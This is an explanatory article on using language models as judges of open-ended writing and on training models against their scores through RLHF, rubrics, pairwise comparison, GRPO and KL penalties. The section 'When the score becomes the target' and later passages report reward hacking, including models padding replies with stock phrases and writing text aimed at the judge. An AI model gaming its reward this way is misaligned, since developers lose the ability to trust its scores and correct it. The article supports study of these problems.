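# Language models as judges of open-ended work, and what happens when models are trained on their scores

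## Why language models are used to grade open-ended work

A language-model judge is a language model that scores a piece of text, usually written by another language model, or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to measure the quality of a model's writing or advice because much of what people want from language models can't be checked against an answer key. Many developers then train the model on the scores so that it produces more of what the judge rates highly.

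### Tasks with and without an answer key

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. One question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer is 0, so a one-line program can check a reply. Developers can check computer code in a similar way, by running it against a set of tests. Another MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which has no single right answer that a program could check a reply against.

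Fiction is an even clearer case, because two good stories on the same topic might not share a sentence. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write 1,000-word short stories from 500 prompts, each of which suggested a topic in one to five words. If the topic were "the last ferry", one good story could follow a deckhand through her final shift, and another could follow a couple who miss the boat. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU score a text by its overlap with a reference answer, so the second story would score poorly if the first were the reference. Zheng and colleagues judged these measures ineffective for most of their questions.

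Ye and Benton call such tasks "fuzzy". A single job often has both fuzzy and checkable parts. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a good coding assistant should write code that other people can maintain, but a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

### How a reward trains a model

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly in response to each error. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller body of chosen material. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model on human-written stories to produce one that writes stories.

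*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of this kind of imitation for summaries. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy the weak examples in its training data along with the good ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, something outside the model returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Research papers call the model being trained the policy. Where an answer key exists, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton credit it with many of the most impressive abilities of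 current systems. The ferry story has no answer key, so a person or another system has to supply the reward.

### From human comparisons to rubrics

People are the obvious source of scores for open-ended work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, they asked contractors for a small number of comparisons. The contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds. The researchers then fitted a second network to those choices and used it to supply the reward for the rest of training. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard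 to specify by formula.

The second network is a reward model. It gives each output a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts how people will choose between them. For two stories A and B, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of readers will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is likewise used to estimate who will win.

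In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human examples. OpenAI then used the method on GPT-3, its general-purpose language model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the resulting InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably.

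RLHF still depends on tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced some of them with labels from a language model. They showed the model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The probabilities the model assigned to the two replies served as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. The researchers then fitted a reward model to both sets and trained against it, as in RLHF. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

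Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained to be harmless using human labels. But the test somewhat favoured the new method. The crowdworkers were told to choose replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

In *Constitutional AI*, the AI's verdicts influenced the trained model indirectly, through the reward model. Developers can also use a judge's scores directly, which they first did widely to measure model performance. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 assess other chatbots' replies to MT-Bench questions, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences often enough that they recommended the approach as a substitute for human ratings.

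By 2025, judges' scores were also used as rewards, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. The criteria for the ferry story might include whether the ferry's last crossing matters to the plot and whether the ending follows from what came before. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace the idea back to Anthropic's constitution, which applied the same principles to every prompt, whereas many newer rubrics fit a single prompt.

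Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then trained a model on a judge's scores against those rubrics. On HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

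That result only partly carries over to fiction. Gunjal and colleagues built their rubrics from reference answers, and rubrics written without them worked less well. A short story has no reference answer. Expert criteria are also expensive to collect. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). Gunjal and colleagues avoided that cost by having language models draft the training rubrics, so a model supplied both the criteria and the verdict.

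According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a number, with a judge that reasons about an output using a rubric. The judge is the model being trained, which learns to evaluate and write at the same time. DeepSeek adds only a small set of human annotations.

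### Why developers use judges

The most immediate reason is that human grading takes a lot of time and money. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but also "exceptionally slow and costly". In the story experiment, Ye and Benton trained their small model directly on expert scores to find out how good it could become, and this took on the order of 100,000 scored stories. At five minutes a story, one reader would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, for a single training run. Ye and Benton used a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, in the expert's place. They were studying a situation in which a person could assess any one output, but the outputs arrive far faster than the few qualified people can read them.

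Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt can reach millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each of many tasks, with rewards delivered quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider having people judge such attempts quickly to be hopelessly impractical.

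Language-model judges are also easier to redirect than human labellers. When a developer changes its safety rules, the old preference data no longer matches them, and, as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, someone has to adjust the data or collect it again. With a judge, the developer edits the written criteria. Bai and colleagues also saw an advantage in openness, because anyone can read a short list of principles, while nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They also warned that handing supervision to AI automates decisions further and may well obscure them. Even when the principles are public, it is much harder to inspect how a model applies them in 182,831 cases.

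Brown-Cohen and Kenton, researchers at Google DeepMind, expect reliance on AI judges to grow. Their best guess is that current AI systems will supply the rewards that train the next generation. People would then spend little time grading outputs and would instead design the rules of the process, audit its results and revise it.

As a result, the judge may be less capable than the model whose work it scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced this situation in the research paper behind the blog post of the same title. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. DeepSeek uses one network for both roles, so its judge is no more capable than the model it scores.

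### When the score becomes the target

A judge's score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that stands in for the quality someone wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model in training raises the proxy without improving that quality. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to clean a table. Nobody knows how to write "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, so an engineer might instead use a reward that rises as the camera sees fewer objects on the table. A robot that sweeps the dishes onto the floor then gets the maximum reward. It can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

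The same logic applies to text, including text whose author trained on a rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a study of rubrics written by language models, treats a rubric used in training as one more proxy. *Constitutional AI* reported an early case. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too long, it could become overly harsh towards harmful requests, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. A kind sentence may well improve one reply to a distressed person, but it is noise when added to nearly every reply. The reward model could not detect the repetition because it scored each reply separately.

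Reward hacking is harder to notice in stories than in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics because they could keep the correct answers out of training and use them to check the judge. The ferry story has no correct answer, which is why the developer turned to a judge and also why the judge's errors are hard to see. If the judge's average score climbs from 60 to 80, the stories may have improved, or the model may have found something that the judge overrates. The developer cannot tell which from the score alone. Kenton and colleagues stress that the score also doesn't show when to stop training.

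Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless the developer adds a safeguard. They propose using a second model that argues against the first. In every set-up they tried, a model that trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it. All of those set-ups used competition mathematics, so the claim about judges in general, and judges of fiction in particular, needs other evidence.

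## How a judge turns a text into a score

Suppose a developer wants a score for a model's story about the deckhand's final shift. The developer first has to describe the whole task in a prompt for the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly short prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 9. It tells the judge to consider first how precisely the text carries out the user's instruction, and then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. The prompt then gives the instruction (here, to write a story about the last ferry) and the story itself, with a marker line before and after it. It ends by telling the judge to reply with only the score.

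The researchers added some of this wording as a defence. In early experiments, models in training had learned to write text aimed at the judge, so they added a rule that any such text should count as very poor work.

None of the rules mentions plot, character or style. The judge's standard for a good ending comes from its training and isn't written down anywhere the developer can read it. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes the criteria used with prompts like this as latent in the model's weights.

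### Scoring one story at a time

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each story alone. Its reply looks like a single digit, but before a language model writes a token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For the deckhand story, the judge might put 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The developer could take the most likely score, which is 7, or calculate the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

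0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

Liu, Yu and colleagues used the expected score as the reward because it separates outputs more finely than the most likely score. They first rescaled the probabilities of the ten allowed scores to add up to 1, since a little probability always goes to tokens that aren't scores. If the story about the couple who miss the boat gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same three scores, its most likely score is also 7, but its expected score is 6.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the loss of this information, when only the most likely score is kept, as a main source of inconsistent verdicts.

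*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average score with the most likely score on pairs of chatbot replies for which people had already picked the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because the most likely score produced so many ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both replies the same most likely score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Within those tied pairs, the average was still higher for the better reply about 70% of the time. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties, as GPT-4o tied on 20% of pairs when it had 99 points to choose from.

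The calculation needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared five judges in *Judging the Judges*, but Google's interface for Gemini returned only the text of the verdict. For the judges whose probabilities they could read, they used a scale of 1 to 5, so that each rating fitted into one token.

Many developers also ask the judge to explain itself before giving a score. People can check the explanation, but writing it first can make the score cruder. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a short explanation cut the spread of GPT-4o's pointwise scores by more than half. Once the judge has written that the ending feels rushed, for example, a low score is almost certain, and the probabilities no longer reflect the other explanations it could have written. When the researchers used average scores, judges that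 skipped the explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. None of these judges were trained in long reasoning, and judges with that training behave differently.

Pointwise judging needs only one call to the judge per story. Its main weakness is that the judge scores each story without seeing the others, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) points out makes it hard to keep the scale consistent across stories. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge that used only about 20 distinct values and tied on 59.8% of pairs. A developer who uses the scores to pick the better of two tied stories is effectively choosing at random.

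### Comparing stories in pairs

A pairwise judge receives two stories in one prompt and names the better one. On the same pairs, pairwise judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised a measure of how often the judge would lead to the right choice from 60.5% to 80.6%. The judge was right 94.1% of the time when the two outputs differed greatly in quality and 66.3% when they were close.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged better when comparing two texts, while smaller models often judged better when scoring one text at a time. When comparing two texts, judges tend to favour the text in one position, either first or second, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

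Training needs a number for each story, but a comparison only gives a winner. So Liu, Yu and colleagues had their model write several outputs to the same prompt and used each output's win rate against the others as its reward. If the deckhand story beats five of the seven others, its reward is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Comparing every pair of n stories takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the judge, which is 28 for 8 stories and 120 for 16. The number doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed roughly six times as long to train against a pairwise judge as against a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they kept their pairwise experiments small. *Tournament-GRPO* reduces the number of comparisons by having outputs advance through rounds, so that not every pair is compared. It used 21 calls per prompt instead of 28, and training took 68 hours instead of 89.

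Win rates have two other problems. They are relative, so the best of eight dull stories gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. A judge's preferences can also run in a circle, with story A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Each story then wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get a reward of 0.5 even though no comparison was a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes ways to measure how often such circles occur.

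### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric splits the verdict into smaller questions. Suppose the rubric for the ferry story has three criteria:

- The last crossing matters to the plot (weight 3).
- The ending follows from what came before (weight 2).
- The story keeps to the requested length (weight 1).

The judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The story's score is the weight it earned divided by the total weight, so if it meets the first and third criteria, it scores (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67. The developer can see that the story lost marks on the ending, which a single overall score of 7.1 would not show.

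Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. A model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively (for example, "the response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding a mistake earned points. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation worked better overall, but the developer can't trace the rating to particular criteria.

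HealthBench, the medical test, also uses penalties. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that applies, and the total is divided by the sum of the positive points alone.

In one example, a patient with haemophilia has blood pressure that keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 points if the reply never directs the user to emergency help. The tested reply mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help. Its total is 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which gives a score of −0.12.

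Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows a conversation's score to stay negative. If a developer used the score as a reward, a floor at zero would give a harmful reply the same reward as a merely useless one, so training would not favor the useless one.

Checking criteria one by one takes many calls to the judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to score 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The rubrics had a median of 12 criteria, and each criterion took a separate call, for a total of 41,180. At 12 criteria each, eight stories would need 96 calls, compared with 8 for pointwise judging and 28 for pairwise. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, can also use several judges, which multiplies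 the number of calls.

Criteria can be yes-or-no questions, graded levels or named categories, and Autorubric accepts all three. According to Shan and Shao, checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques capture more but are hard to turn into a number.

### Whether the weights do what they appear to do

Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence on the total score. Suppose a developer gives two criteria the same weight and scores each by the judge's probability of "yes". The first criterion is that a ferry appears in the story, and the judge's probability averages 0.95 when one does and 0.05 when none does. The second is that the ending follows from what came before. This is harder to judge, and the probability averages 0.65 when the criterion is met and 0.35 when it isn't. Meeting the first criterion therefore raises the total by an average of 0.9, while meeting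 the second raises it by only 0.3, so the easier criterion has three times the influence.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this effect using texts with known answers for every criterion. When they rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same influence, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the scores on a criterion the judge is hesitant about also stretches the noise in them. Converting every score to yes or no reduced the share to 31.4% because it created so many ties. Their own method limits how far any one criterion can separate two outputs, and it gave the best rankings of the methods they compared.

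The evidence on how to weight criteria is mixed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a model compare criteria two at a time for importance, and the resulting weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from more elaborate ways of combining scores, but its simplest method already rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored slightly higher on a HealthBench subset, at 38.8% compared with 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%. Having the right criteria seems to matter more than setting their weights precisely.

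### Where the criteria come from

Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, physicians wrote 35,028 for a specific conversation, and the other 6,152 were shared across many. The ferry rubric also has both kinds. The criterion that the ending should follow from what came before could apply to any story, but the criterion that the last crossing should matter applies only to this one.

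Gunjal and colleagues had a model draft rubrics for a set of questions. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 at first, for safety. The model turned this into seven criteria. The two with the most weight require the correct formula and the cautious dose, and one with less weight requires an explanation of why a partial correction is safer.

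Gunjal and colleagues then compared several sources of rubrics by training the same small model on each and testing it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Source of the training score | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
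| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

When the model had a good answer to work from, its rubrics were about as useful as the physicians'. The rubrics it wrote without one lost most of their advantage over simply showing the judge a reference answer. In a separate comparison, rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

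Fiction has no reference answer, but a model can still write criteria from the instruction alone, as in the work of Liu, Yu and colleagues. *Auto-Rubric* infers criteria from pairs of outputs, and readers only have to say which text in each pair they prefer. Developers can also fit a rubric to examples of expert writing.

### Reward models, prompted judges and fine-tuned judges

Each of these formats needs a model to do the scoring. The reward models used in RLHF are usually quick to run, but they return only a number, so the developer can't tell from a low score whether a story's plot or its dialogue was at fault.

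A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions. It needs no further training, but its standards may differ from those the developer intends.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples can close much of that gap. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and collected its scores for about 164,000 outputs. They measured agreement with it on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, scored 41.7 with only a prompt and 87.8 after fine-tuning on the reference judge's scores. These figures measure how well a small model copies a larger one, so they don't establish that either would agree with a human reader.

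A rubric helped the untrained judge much more than the trained one. Criteria written by the reference judge raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 afterward. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that rubrics helped the smallest judges most.

Even with a fixed rubric, the choice of judge affects the result. *Judging the Judges* trained the same small model against five judges, using the same rubrics and prompt for each. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score by about as much as training against the worst judge did.

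### Training a judge to reason

A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. In the first, called distillation, a smaller model learned to reproduce the score and written reasoning that a stronger reference judge gave for each output.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the judge now as the model in training. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here each attempt was a piece of reasoning followed by a score. If the reference judge gave a text the score s and the smaller judge gave it t, the reward was

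1 − (t − s)² / 81

where 81 is the square of the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 9. A judge that answers 5 when the reference score is 7 earns 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95. A reply without a valid score earns −1. The formula therefore punishes an unusable reply much more than a moderate error, and the main benefit of this stage was indeed tidier output. After distillation alone, 5–10% of the judge's replies were badly formed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping. Reinforcement learning cut that to under 1%.

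Most of the judge's skill seems to have come from reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-weight judge trained only that way reached an agreement of 86.0, compared with 89.3 for one that went through both stages. The length of the reasoning made a bigger difference than the additional stage. Judges that imitated brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, reached 79.9, while the judge that reached 89.3 averaged 982 tokens. Generating that much text takes a lot of computation, and during the later training runs the reasoning judge occupied 32 graphics processors, as many as the model it was scoring. High agreement on a fixed test set also poorly predicted how reliable a judge remains when another model trains against it.

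Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used a similar method for fiction, but started from human preferences. Professional screenwriters chose the better of two story continuations for more than 4,000 pairs, without recording their reasons. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the missing analysis, covering matters such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement. The model judged each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders. The researchers kept an example only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice.

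About 1,400 examples remained after filtering, so on roughly two-thirds of the pairs, Gemini, a leading model, either changed its choice when the order of the stories was swapped or disagreed with the professional screenwriter. Gemini also wrote the remaining explanations. They support the screenwriter's choice, but the screenwriter may have had quite different reasons for it.

Li and colleagues used the rejected pairs in the reinforcement learning stage, where the judge received +1 for matching the screenwriter's choice and −1 for missing it. They gave extra weight to confident mistakes and unconfident correct answers, and less to confident correct answers. Because professional labels are expensive, they added pairs on which several leading models agreed regardless of which text came first. These extra labels teach the judge the models' shared preferences, which screenwriters may not hold.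 The finished judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

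## How the score trains a writing model

The training algorithm has to turn a judge's score for one story into changes to millions or billions of weights. Many developers do this with GRPO, which Liu, Yu and colleagues used to train their reasoning judge. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for a model that solves mathematics problems, but the method suits any task in which a model can make several attempts and each one can be scored.

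### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about the last ferry. A GRPO step on this prompt has four parts:

1. The trained model writes several stories. It picks each token partly at random, so the stories differ.
2. The judge scores each story.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each story's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the story's advantage.
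4. The algorithm changes the weights so that stories with a positive advantage become more likely and stories with a negative advantage become less likely.

If story i receives the reward r(i), its advantage is

A(i) = (r(i) − average of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Earlier RLHF systems often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this network is typically about as large as the model in training, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. GRPO uses the group's average as the expectation instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more outputs per prompt than with older methods, because a story's advantage depends entirely on the other stories in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs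 per question.

The judge gives one score to the whole story, so every token in the story gets the same advantage. If the highest-scoring story contains a clumsy sentence, the training update makes that sentence more likely too. Over many groups this effect should largely cancel out, because clumsy sentences also appear in low-scoring stories. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, but a story doesn't divide into steps that are right or wrong.

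GRPO also limits how much the model can gain from changing any one token's probability in a single update. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28 times the token's earlier probability. Suppose the model gave "groaned" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote a high-scoring story. Raising that probability improves the training objective only up to 0.128. The updated model then writes new stories, and the next update can raise the probability again.

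### How one wrong score affects the whole group

If four ferry stories have true qualities of 6, 7, 5 and 6, a perfect judge would give them exactly those scores. The scores average 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The second story is one point above the average, so it gets an advantage of 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

Now suppose the judge overrates the fourth story by 2 points, perhaps because it is full of elaborate similes. The average rises to 6.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.12.

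| Story | True quality | Advantage with a perfect judge | Judge's score | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.41 | 7 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.41 | 5 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1.34 |

The overrated story now gets the strongest reinforcement, and the best story gets less than a third of the advantage it should have. The judge scored the first story correctly, but its score is now below the group's average, so training makes that story less likely.

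Adding the same amount to every story's score does no such harm. If the judge adds 2 points to all four true scores, they become 8, 9, 7 and 8. The average also rises by 2, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages are again 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The judge therefore only has to get the order of the stories and the gaps between their scores right within each group, and its scores can mean different things from one prompt to the next.

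Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. A judge that gives 6.0, 6.1, 5.9 and 6.0 produces the same four advantages as the perfect judge. This helps if the judge squeezes real differences into a narrow range. But if the four stories are equally good and the small differences are noise, the division turns that noise into full-sized advantages. *GLM-5* describes training agents by subtracting the average without dividing. In the example with the overrated story, that would give advantages of −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 1.5, so the wrong story would still come first.

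Over a long training run, a judge's errors matter most when they follow a pattern. Overrating a random story in each group reinforces different features each time, whereas overrating every story with elaborate similes pushes the model toward such similes whenever a group contains one of those stories.

### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

GRPO treats the win rates from a pairwise judge like any other scores. If the judge in the example compares all four stories and still overrates the fourth by 2 points, the win rates are 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 1. The advantages are −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34, the same as before.

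The two methods respond differently to a larger error. If the judge overrates the fourth story by 3 points, the best story's advantage falls from 0.45 to 0.17 when the stories are scored one at a time. The win rates don't change, because the order of the stories is the same. A single extreme score therefore does less damage when the reward is a win rate. But a win rate ignores margins, so an error just large enough to put the fourth story ahead of the second has the same effect as a much larger one.

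Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so developers have found ways to get a reward from fewer comparisons. Li and colleagues, who trained their judge on screenwriters' choices, pick one story in each group at random as the reference. The judge compares each of the others with it, and a story gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses. For eight stories, this takes 7 comparisons instead of 28. But the reward is coarse. If the reference is the best story in the group, all the others get −1, and the rewards don't show the algorithm which of those is better.

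*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer StepFun, compares every response with a fixed reference instead. The judge reasons about the two texts and returns a score for its confidence that the new one wins. The developers subtract a penalty for length from this score, then convert the result into an expected win rate with the formula that links reward-model scores to people's choices. Under that formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. A half-point length penalty would reduce the reward for that response from about 0.73 to 0.62.

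For these tasks, StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts in every round. Judging each response against a reference takes 4,096 comparisons, while judging every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 14,336. A fixed reference also gives the developer a stable standard, but it becomes less useful as the trained model improves, because once nearly every response beats the reference, the win rates bunch together near 1.

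### The KL penalty

Nothing in the advantage formula stops the model from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of its starting version. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a language model it is the average of

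log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

over the tokens that the trained model writes. The penalty is this average multiplied by a coefficient that the developer chooses.

*DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence one token at a time. If q is the starting model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's probability, the estimate is

q − log(q) − 1

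For a token whose probability hasn't changed, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has raised the probability of "groaned" from 0.1 to 0.4, q is 0.25 and the penalty is about 0.64 before weighting. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, which would reduce it to about 0.025. A model that starts to use "groaned" everywhere incurs this penalty each time, and has to gain enough reward to offset it.

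According to *DeepSeekMath*, the standard reason for such a penalty is to prevent over-optimisation. The starting model's text is fairly ordinary, so the reward model or judge is more likely to score it sensibly than text unlike anything a person would write. But the penalty is the same for a subtle ending that the starting model would rarely have written as for an equally improbable trick that wins an undeserved high score, so a strong penalty discourages both.

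Developers disagree about how large the penalty should be. StepFun used a coefficient of only 0.001 and applied the penalty only in the final stage. Z.ai removed it to speed up learning when training GLM-5 on reasoning tasks. Removing the penalty is less risky for reasoning than for fiction, because the reward on those tasks depended only on whether the model had succeeded.

The penalty's effect also depends on which version of the model it measures change from. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that periodically replaces this reference with the latest trained model. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each stage, but over several stages the model can still end up far from where it began.

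### Combining quality with instructions

A good writing model also has to do what the user asked, and a reward for quality alone can discourage this. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a request for an advertising slogan of no more than 15 words that begins with X. A slogan that meets both conditions scores 8.9 for quality, but a 16-word slogan scores 9.0, so training on quality alone would favour the longer one.

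Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards uses two models to score each text. The first is a conventional reward model trained on 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had chosen the better one. The second is a prompted judge that turns the user's request into a checklist and passes a text only if it meets every item. If a text fails, the method subtracts a penalty from its quality score. The penalty is large enough to put every failing text below its group's average, so these texts always have a negative advantage.

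Suppose three ferry stories score 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and the second is longer than the user requested. On quality alone, the first two stories would both get an advantage of 0.71. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 1 would leave the second story at 7, still above the new average of 6, so training would continue to reinforce it. Liao and colleagues calculate the penalty from the group:

penalty = (n × v + n × m − S) / (n − k)

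Here n is the number of stories, k is the number that fail, v is the highest score among those that fail, S is the sum of all scores, and m is how far below the average the failing stories must score. With m set to 1, the penalty is (3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4. The second story's score drops from 8 to 4, the average becomes 5, and the story's advantage falls to −0.46.

The method also discards groups from which the model would learn little, such as those where every text fails the checklist or every text scores very highly. If all the texts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

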